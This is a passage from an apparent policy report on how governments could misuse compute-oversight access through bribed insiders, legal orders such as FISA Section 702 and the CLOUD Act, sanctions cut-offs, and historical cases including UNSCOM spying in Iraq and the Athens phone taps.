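The repeated-play condition hardly applies to an individual. An inspector, engineer or records clerk receives no share of b, so that person would lose at most a job if the regime collapsed. The decision depends instead on the payment, the chance of arrest and the length of the sentence. A foreign service with the $10 million budget described above could offer a sum that would change most people's lives and still have money left for the rest of the operation. Other insiders act out of ideology, resentment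 or fear for relatives abroad, and may do so without payment.

Developers take the danger seriously. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people with false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure staff after they join. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its employees. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged human intelligence methods highly feasible even for weak attackers. They were assessing the theft of insights, which a person can carry out in memory, whereas weights are far too large to take that way.

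In a much more mundane documented case, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks before the tip, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

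The people who misused their access worked for suppliers, not for Anthropic, and the company learned of the misuse from an outsider. Inspectors and auditors under a compute regime would be in a similar position, because they would have real access to a developer's systems but answer to a different employer. A regime that sends them to many sites also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to approach, and the service needs only one of them to agree.

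## Legal orders that make providers hand over data or cut off customers

A state can get data from a compute provider by sending a legal order, without hacking the provider or recruiting one of its engineers. The provider's own staff will retrieve the data with the tools they use every day, and the law often forbids them to tell the customer. For data that the provider can read, no other method is as easy and reliable.

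A provider can hand over only the data it has, and compute oversight can require it to collect more. If a regime makes a provider trace its customers' owners, log their usage and classify their workloads, an agency with the right statutory authority can demand those records for another purpose. Such a demand may be lawful in the agency's own country and still be misuse if the regime required the records for compute oversight alone. A confidentiality clause in the regime's rules would protect the records only if it takes precedence over the statute behind the order.

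### Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, without a court order for each target. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, with their procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. The court, which sits in secret, approves it or demands changes. The two officials then send written directives that compel providers to help, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains. The government estimates it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

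A target must be a non-US person whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. "Person" includes companies here, so a foreign AI laboratory could be a target, but a private company incorporated in the United States could not.

Collection under Section 702 must be for foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), that includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US national defence or foreign affairs. A foreign laboratory's training schedule could fit that description, especially if the foreign government funds the laboratory. Executive Order 14086 of 2022 narrows the purpose somewhat by prohibiting the collection of foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but it allows such collection to protect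 national security. A president can revoke the order without Congress.

Cloud companies fell under Section 702 from the start, because the law covered anyone who offers computer storage or processing to the public. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, but exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and places such as hotels. The New York Times reported that month that the change followed a secret court dispute in which the operator of a cloud-computing data centre successfully argued that the old definition did not cover it.

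For AI compute, the 2024 change therefore matters most for companies that own the building or maintain the racks but have no account relationship with the developer. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, objected that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. The Justice Department had promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of company in the court dispute, but Congress did not write that promise into the 2024 law.

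Customers normally never learn of a directive, and providers may publish only rough counts. Microsoft publishes its counts for each half-year in bands of 500. Heim and colleagues claim that the US government demanded access to tens of thousands of Microsoft accounts in 2022. For the first half of 2016, Microsoft reported that orders for content under the Act affected between 12,000 and 12,499 accounts. Two half-years of that size would total roughly 25,000, so the claim is plausible in scale, but this doesn't confirm the 2022 number. The total would also count an account twice if orders covered it in both half-years, and one person may have several accounts. The counts cover all orders for content under the Act, not only those under Section 702, and don't separate companies that train AI from individual email users.

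### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) attributes this to the 2008 law that created the section, which lets any order or directive in force at the lapse run until its own expiry date. According to lawmakers and congressional aides, the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, but the court's order was still unpublished in late June. The Brennan Center argued before the lapse that surveillance could continue until March 2027, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the Center's calculated date as 17 March.

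Providers therefore can't treat existing directives as void. They may challenge a directive before the court, but the court may hold them in contempt if they simply refuse to comply. They keep their legal immunity for complying. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2008 precedent in which the court enforced a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after the certification expires, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For a private laboratory in Germany or Japan, that standard would be much harder to meet than the current one. In June, the chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

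The renewal failed partly because Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Seven Republicans joined them when a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, and the House then failed to pass a short-term extension.

In November, three senior officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the CIA, asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress sat, because he expected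 the new Congress to pass "a very different 702".

On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups opposed dealing with Section 702 in the defence bill. *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same argument. Negotiators from the two chambers had not settled the question by 18 November, and Section 702 was still lapsed in early December.

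Most of this dispute is about searching the collected data for Americans' communications. The groups want agencies to get a warrant first, which would not help a foreign AI developer. The definition of a service provider gets less attention but matters more for compute. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow that definition, and so might release some data centre operators from the duty to help.

### The CLOUD Act

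The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a tool for criminal investigations. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not cover emails stored there, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress then amended the law so that a provider under US jurisdiction that receives a warrant must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

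To get a customer's content, a prosecutor needs a warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. The customer may be of any nationality. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the warrant, often for up to a year. A prosecutor can get account records with less than a warrant, and these records resemble what a know-your-customer rule would collect.

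The Act gives providers a specific way to object when disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has concluded an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had agreements in force by 2024. The agreements also let British and Australian authorities send orders directly to American providers when investigating serious crimes, although they may not use these orders to target Americans. Germany had no agreement, so a provider with a German customer would have to rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh foreign law.

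Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened, but people often leave that part out when they quote him. His testimony is evidence that the data is exposed, but it documents no case of such a transfer.

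### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. The duty covers companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as well as individual engineers, whatever the customer's nationality.

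The permitted purposes include national security, territorial integrity and the sustainable development of the economy and society, so the statute doesn't clearly exclude commercial information. Article 19, however, forbids intelligence staff to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets. The law relies on approval within the state and doesn't provide for an independent court to review a demand beforehand. China doesn't publish even rough counts of such demands.

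Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 goes. A legal opinion commissioned by Huawei concluded that the law doesn't authorise the state to make a company plant backdoors in equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the text hardly matters, since no Chinese company could refuse a serious demand from the security services and expect a court to back it. Clarke has the better argument about demands inside China. The outcome is less clear at a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, where local managers would commit a crime by complying. The state might prefer to approach individual employees there. The section on institutions covers rules that address this risk by limiting which foreign staff may work at a site.

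The comparison with the United States is less one-sided than either government claims. One real difference is that an American provider can challenge a directive in court, and courts sometimes rule against the government, as the data centre dispute shows. But a foreign customer of either country's providers can become an intelligence target even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing, and it will probably never find out.

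### Britain's technical capability notices

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator, a term broad enough to include many cloud services. The notice requires the operator to be able to comply with future warrants, and it can require the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. A judicial commissioner, who must have held senior judicial office, must first approve the notice. The authorities still need a separate warrant to collect any data. The operator may not reveal that the notice exists without the Home Secretary's permission.

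In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had served such a notice on Apple to gain access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users in other countries. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple holds no key to most of a user's stored data. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain instead of building a way in, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for complaints about surveillance. In April, the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

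Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, this time limited to British users.

A provider that offered confidential computing could face the same demand. The state would require it to keep a way of opening the protected hardware, without asking for anyone's model. That weakness would affect every customer on the service, and any attacker who found it could exploit it. A large company might respond as Apple did, by removing the protection altogether, but that left British users more exposed to ordinary warrants.

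### Could an order reach model weights?

US prosecutors might suspect the German developer in the earlier example, which rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider, of selling services to a company under sanctions. They could ask a judge for a warrant naming the storage account that holds the weights, if they could show that the weights were evidence of the crime. Storing the weights in Malaysia would not prevent this, because the American provider controls the account.

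The wording of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended, might cover model weights. The Act covers data that a customer sends to a processing service and data "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. Training fits that description rather well, but Congress had nothing like it in mind in 1986, and a court might still find that weights are not "communications".

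In the intelligence route, the agencies would first target the developer or one of its employees under Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos and device backups among the stored content that orders under the Act may require. A weights file in cloud storage is similar in form. The agencies would need a foreign intelligence reason that fits their certification, and Executive Order 14086 would bar them from passing the model to an American competitor for commercial gain. Malaysia, as the host state, could also send its own police into the building.

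Moving the machines from Malaysia to Virginia would remove the risk from Malaysian legal orders and leave the risk from American ones much the same. But if the developer encrypted the weights, kept the keys, and used hardware that shuts the provider out, the provider could hand over only encrypted data, as long as the protection works as advertised. The section on encryption discusses whether it does.

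An American developer that rents capacity abroad would be roughly as exposed as the German developer, though the danger comes from states other than the US. Section 702 does not allow US intelligence agencies to target the developer, wherever its machines are, and US prosecutors can serve it directly, so they would not need to go through the provider. But if the developer rents from a British company in Britain, British warrants apply to the provider. The CLOUD Act agreement's ban on targeting Americans doesn't help, because Britain isn't using the agreement. If the developer rents from a Chinese company in Singapore, China has authority over the company and Singapore has authority over the site.

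There is no publicly known case of a state using a legal order to take a model's weights from a compute provider. This is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be for physical seizures, because the powers a state would most likely use are secret. Another reason for the absence of known cases is that few of the foreign models the United States would most want to examine are hosted in American clouds, and the developers of many of the best ones publish their weights anyway. Other states have more to gain from such orders when an American company runs an unreleased or closed model in their territory.

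Legal process can reach AI models and their training data, as two cases unrelated to espionage show. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts inspect training data on secured computers. Neither case gave a government a copy of the models or data.

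### What the US constitution would stop

Lu concludes that the United States could probably turn such orders into a routine duty for providers to report objective usage figures, but that forcing access to encrypted content, or requiring providers to write decryption tools, may be unconstitutional.

The first half of this rests on the third-party doctrine. Courts have held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover information someone voluntarily gives to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed police to obtain, without a warrant, the numbers a man had dialled, since the telephone company recorded them for its own purposes. Appeals courts treat internet addresses the same way. Lu argues by analogy that a customer has no protected privacy in how many chips it rented or for how long.

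Providers might object under the First Amendment, which restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. Courts are lenient when the law requires a business to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to produce. A requirement to report how much compute a training run used should survive a challenge. A requirement to report whether the resulting model could help a hacker might not, because the provider would have to give an opinion.

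It is harder to say whether the law protects the content of customers' data. Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase, whose owner can reasonably expect privacy. She also points to *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone's location history because it revealed so much. She concedes that courts haven't settled whether the same holds for data in the cloud. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of the Fourth Amendment, has argued that encrypting data doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, just as writing in a foreign language doesn't. Courts also disagree on whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

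The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies, so it matters whether a provider searches on the government's behalf. The best precedents concern images of child abuse. Federal law requires platforms to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to search, and appeals courts have therefore held that a platform that scans its users' files isn't acting for the government. If a law instead required compute providers to inspect training data they had never inspected, Lu expects that courts might treat the providers as government agents and each inspection as a government search.

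If a provider bans dangerous training in its terms and chooses to monitor for it, the provider can claim a business reason for the search, and the Fourth Amendment may not apply. A voluntary scheme like the proposed Cloud Security Act could therefore expose more of a customer's data than a mandatory one. Customers still have some protection, since two appeals courts have held that officials may not open files that only an automated system had flagged, though two other appeals courts have been more permissive.

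Lu's argument about decryption tools relies on rulings that computer code can be speech. Requiring Amazon, Microsoft or Google to write a backdoor would force them to contradict their own privacy promises, so the government would have to show that the measure was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A backdoor into every account would probably fail that test, because very few customers train dangerous models and those who do could add their own encryption.

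The claim that making a provider write code compels speech is the weakest part of the argument. The court that issued *Bernstein*, the best-known ruling that code is speech, later withdrew it. The FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a gunman's phone ended without a ruling on the question because the FBI got in by other means. Since 1994, US law has also required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap. That law mostly spares them from breaking encryption to which they hold no key, but it is hard to see why requiring a network designed for wiretaps would be acceptable if requiring a cloud designed for inspection would violate free speech.

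Lu says the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required providers to examine customers' models or data. This fits badly with her later claim that the rule would not make providers government agents, since it required them to report only what they already knew. If the later reading is right, the draft was much less intrusive than her earlier one implies.

The biggest weakness is that the Fourth Amendment may not protect foreign customers, who were the subject of the draft rule. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by US agents. A German company with data on a server in Virginia has a somewhat stronger claim, but it could still fail. In the 2008 surveillance case, which involved Yahoo, the appeals court also recognised a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant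 requirement. Lu's First Amendment argument avoids the problem of foreign customers' rights because it relies on the American provider's own right, but it protects those customers only as long as the provider is willing to assert that right.

Even for Americans, the Fourth Amendment usually determines only what the government must show to obtain data, and with a warrant the government can obtain content. Lu's analysis is therefore more useful for judging blanket monitoring than for judging a single well-founded order. She recommends that regulators stick to usage figures and, where possible, to technology that reveals only whether a customer complies, and she accepts that they would learn less.

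### Orders to cut off customers

A state can also forbid a provider to serve someone, usually through sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president declare an emergency and block named people and organisations. American companies then need a licence to provide them with services, and breaking this rule can be a crime. The listing is public, unlike a surveillance order, but no judge has to approve it beforehand, and courts that review it afterwards tend to defer to the government.

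In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of US and Israeli personnel, and the United States imposed them on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European politicians took this as proof that the US government could cut off their institutions' access to American technology services.

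Microsoft disputed that reading, saying it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, since one man lost his account while the court kept its service. Microsoft's statement does not make clear whether the company or the court disconnected him, or whether US officials ever asked for it. They may not have needed to, because a sanctions listing makes every American supplier responsible for its own compliance.

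That limits Microsoft's main assurance to European customers, a promise made two weeks before the report to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. A listing of one customer is not an order to suspend those operations, and a provider that complies with the listing may have nothing to contest.

A clearer case came two months later, in July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid in full and that no Indian or American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows that a provider may cut off a whole company under pressure from a jurisdiction where neither it nor the customer is based, and that a customer can sometimes get service back quickly by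 suing in a local court. China has a comparable power under its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets the government forbid organisations in China to deal with people and companies it lists.

An AI developer would find it harder to move than Khan did, since a new email account takes only minutes to open. A developer in the middle of a run on 100,000 chips can't find another 100,000 that week. Even if it has copies of its weights elsewhere, it loses weeks of work, and if it serves its model to the public from the same machines, that service goes offline. The US rule on remote access from November 2026 creates a similar dependence for companies with headquarters in China, since data centres above its threshold will need a licence to go on serving them. Keeping chips from those companies is the rule's stated purpose, so using it that way isn't misuse, but threatening to refuse a licence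 in order to win an unrelated trade concession would be.

Compute oversight would make such threats more precise. A sanctions official today needs to know which companies matter and who supplies them. Pooled usage records would show which foreign developers depend on a single provider and when an interruption would harm them most. If the state could also disable chips remotely (covered in a later section), it would no longer need the provider's cooperation.

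Some customers do leave. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package, according to the newspaper Handelsblatt. The loss to Microsoft is small, and customers of frontier compute have no comparable substitute they could adopt within a year.

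## Past cases of oversight access put to other uses

No compute oversight regime is old enough to have a history of abuse. The record of older regimes is therefore the best test of Heim and colleagues' claim that states have strong incentives to misuse oversight access. In Iraq, American intelligence made use of UN weapons inspectors' access. In China, according to the US government, officials used permit reviews to obtain technology for domestic companies. In Greece and the United States, intruders took over systems that phone companies had installed for the police.

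### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. The inspectors had the right to enter any site and read any record, immediately and without conditions. Most were on loan from national governments, which paid them.

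From 1993 UNSCOM monitored weapons sites and research facilities with video cameras, eventually at more than 300 places. Inspectors at first drove to the sites to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article, reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops in the field. Military planners in Washington valued this traffic, but it had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

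The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head about the operation but not the commission's successive heads, the diplomats Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and Richard Butler of Australia. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relays, who disclosed very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

A second eavesdropping operation is harder to classify, because UNSCOM's leaders knew of it. Inspectors used scanners to listen to the radios Iraqi security units used to coordinate hiding weapons. Time reported that Israel's Mossad supplied scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks. The eavesdropping was arguably within UNSCOM's mandate, since Iraq was obstructing the inspections. But the same units also protected Saddam Hussein. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman,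 1999) reported that American officials confirmed the United States had listened to them intermittently for nearly three years. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials had described such intelligence the day before as a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. An inspection can thus produce intelligence for a state without anyone breaking a rule, if what is inspected is closely connected to what the state wants to know.

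The hidden antennas are a better test of the incentive claim, because officials told Gellman why they had approved them. The officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but they judged the stakes in the conflict with Iraq so high, and discovery so unlikely, that the risk was worth taking. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to a large V and a small q. They also wanted their own channel because they did not trust UNSCOM to last. One official said they had not wanted to rely on a body "that might or might not continue to operate". As in the repeated game, doubts about the regime's future made misuse more attractive.

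Their estimate of q was too optimistic. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were running an interception operation from the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message. In May 1997, fourteen months after the relays went into service, the British asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation and got none. At least two other governments therefore had some idea of the operation well before UNSCOM's own leaders did.

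Gellman's sources were anonymous officials and classified documents, and the US government did not confirm the hidden antennas. In January 1999 a senior official had told reporters that everyone the United States sent to UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM. By March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat that denial to Gellman. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but insisted that all of it was meant to help UNSCOM break Iraq's concealment, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

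Ekeus did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have found anything that did not belong there. The objection is serious, though an extra antenna is easier to miss in a radio station than almost anywhere else. Butler told an associate that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The refusal to repeat the denials makes the account broadly credible, but it remains an allegation about a secret programme.

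UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq then refused to let inspectors back in. The reports did not end the inspections, but they made UNSCOM very hard to revive. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports made much of the accusation look true. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

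Inspectors did not return until November 2002. For those four years the United States, too, was without its best source on Iraqi weapons, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq partly over stockpiles that turned out not to exist. The spying was only one cause of the gap in inspections and should not be blamed for the war, but the people who weighed the risk in 1996 are unlikely to have expected so large a loss.

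### What the UN changed for UNMOVIC

A UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its first head, Hans Blix, drew up the organisational plan that the United Nations (2000) published the following April.

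Under the plan, the UN employed and paid most of the staff, so they were covered by Article 100 of the UN Charter, under which they could not seek or accept instructions from any government and governments promised not to influence them. UNMOVIC could take experts whom a government supplied free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. The commission's money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, as the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* fact sheet explains, so it did not depend on gifts from interested governments.

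The plan also made one of UNMOVIC's own divisions responsible for installing and maintaining all equipment, the job that had given the American technicians their opportunity. It limited access to the central database to people who needed it for their work. Governments could pass intelligence only to the chairman and a single office, and the flow had to be "one-way only". As a necessary exception, UNMOVIC could tell intelligence providers what it was interested in, and a well-informed intelligence service can learn something from that.

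These rules were sensible and addressed how the antennas had reportedly got into Iraq, but they could not show whether a UN employee secretly worked for someone else. The Security Council backed the plan unanimously, but the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, observed that disquiet persisted. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* reported that Iraq's deputy prime minister repeated the same month that inspectors would not be allowed back. Iraq relented in 2002 under threat of invasion, and the inspectors then had less than four months before the war, which is too short a time to tell whether the new rules worked. Blix later said he suspected that someone had bugged his office and his home in New York, which no staffing rule could have stopped.

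### Chinese permits and foreign technology

The most detailed allegations that a government used regulatory review to help its own industry come from an American trade investigation of China. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to investigate unfair practices abroad and the government to retaliate. The office held a public hearing in October 2017 and received about 70 written submissions from companies, trade associations, law firms and others. A White House memorandum of March 2018 summarised the findings. The first was that China used limits on foreign ownership, including joint-venture requirements, to "require or pressure technology transfer" from American to Chinese companies. The finding also covered China's use of administrative reviews and licensing procedures for the same purpose.

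The Trade Representative's full report described two ways this happened. In the first, a company needed a permit and could operate only with a Chinese partner, and officials indicated, usually orally, that the permit depended on sharing technology with that partner. In the second, a company had to submit detailed technical information for a safety, environmental or product review. Panels of outside experts read it, and some of these experts had ties to the company's competitors. The second is the closer parallel to compute oversight because the reviewers often had a legitimate reason to ask for the information.

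The report also covered cloud computing. Foreign companies could not hold the licence needed to provide cloud services in China, so they had to work through a Chinese company. In 2017 Amazon sold the hardware of its Beijing cloud region to its local partner, Sinnet, for up to two billion yuan, though it said it kept its intellectual property. An openly stated ownership rule like this is protectionism, which a government may adopt as policy. The allegation of misuse concerns the unwritten conditions. If they existed, they broke the commitment China made when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 not to make investment approvals depend on technology transfer.

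The evidence has weaknesses. The investigator was one side in a trade dispute, many of the companies stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, and oral pressure leaves no documents. Surveys by business groups give some idea of how common the practice was. In a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, 19% of respondents said they had been asked to transfer technology in the past year. A third of those, or about 6% of all respondents, said the request came from a central government body. In a 2019 survey by the EU's chamber of commerce in China, 20% of respondents said they had felt compelled to transfer technology. The practice therefore seems to have been real but far from universal, though these surveys do not separate pressure during permit reviews from pressure by business partners.

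China denied the charge in a white paper of September 2018, arguing that no Chinese law required foreign companies to hand over technology and that they did so under voluntary contracts from which they profited. The claim about the law was largely true but did not address the complaint about unwritten pressure.

China then changed its laws anyway. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, bars officials from using administrative means to force technology transfer. An April 2019 amendment to the Administrative Licensing Law bars them from making such a transfer a condition of a permit, and bars officials and expert reviewers from disclosing an applicant's trade secrets without consent. These rules closely match the American complaint, but they are not an admission, since China could describe them as reassurance for investors.

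It is disputed whether practice changed. FreightWaves' *USTR* reports that the Trade Representative's office concluded in November 2018, before the new laws, that China had not stopped and that cyber theft had grown more frequent and sophisticated since March. The office again found in a 2024 review that many of the practices persisted. No neutral body has settled the matter. President Trump had ordered a decision on tariffs and a WTO case about China's licensing rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade*, but the case ended without a ruling. When China challenged the tariffs, a WTO panel found in 2020 that they broke trade rules, but it did not decide whether China had forced anyone to transfer technology.

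The tariffs eventually covered hundreds of billions of dollars of trade a year, and China imposed its own in return. Yet most foreign companies kept applying for permits, because they wanted access to the Chinese market more than they feared losing their secrets. AI developers with few compute suppliers may likewise stay with their providers despite this risk.

### The Athens phone taps

Phone networks contain a function for tapping calls so that operators can carry out warrants. The police bring a court order, the operator enters a number, and the network sends the police a copy of each call. Vodafone's Greek network acquired this function in early 2003 in an upgrade from its Swedish supplier, Ericsson. But according to *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to manage taps and keep records for auditors, so the company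 lacked the usual means of supervising the function.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone secretly installed software that turned on Vodafone's call-interception function for about 100 phones and copied their calls to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. The taps ran for nearly seven months. In January 2005, the intruders made a faulty update to their software that stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why, and this led to the discovery of the taps.

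Vodafone then removed the software almost at once, which warned the intruders before the police could locate their phones. During a later upgrade, it lost the records of who had logged in, and it destroyed the visitors' book for the period under its normal retention rules. The network's log of commands went back only five days, because billing data had priority for the disk space. The Greek privacy regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006. By then Vodafone had ordered the missing management program. Greece's rules on how operators must handle interception had taken effect on 10 March 2005, the day officials told the prime minister about the tap on his phone.

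Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. They mention theories involving employees, an industrial rival and American intelligence, but endorse none. In 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for a former official of the US embassy. The same year, the journalist James Bamford reported, citing former intelligence officials, that Greece had invited the National Security Agency to help with surveillance for the Olympics and that the agency had secretly continued afterwards. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the case resembles UNSCOM's more than an ordinary break-in, because a partner exceeded the temporary permission it had been given.

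The built-in function saved the intruders from having to build the part that copies calls, but they still had to get into the network and write about 6,500 lines of unusually specialised code. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* recounts that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in interception invites abuse, and that his colleague Steven Bellovin agreed but stressed logging and procedure. Bellovin's point may be more useful for compute. Vodafone's worst failure was to have the capability without the controls, and a provider could easily repeat it if a chip maker shipped a shut-off or monitoring function years before any regulator had decided how to supervise it.

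### Salt Typhoon and the lists of wiretap targets

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, which denies involvement. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group broke into at least nine large American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders".

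The joint statement lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order data separately and does not claim that one led to the other. Many accounts nevertheless treat the affair as proof that foreign spies listened to Americans through the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) comes close to this, attributing the group's ability to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign to its access to networks that included those systems. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the group wanted broad access to Americans' information, and that the surveillance data was only a part of this.

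The intruders could have stolen call records from any phone company even without a wiretap law, but because of the law, the companies also held information about whom the US government was watching. A foreign intelligence service that obtains such a list can see which of its agents the FBI has found, warn them, and feed investigators false information.

The FBI later lost similar data from one of its own systems, so the data was exposed at the overseer as well as at the companies it oversaw. On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that stores records of surveillance targets' incoming and outgoing calls, but not what was said. Nextgov/FCW reported that the intruders got in through a third party and that targets' phone numbers were exposed. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. Bloomberg's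 *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal details of people under investigation.

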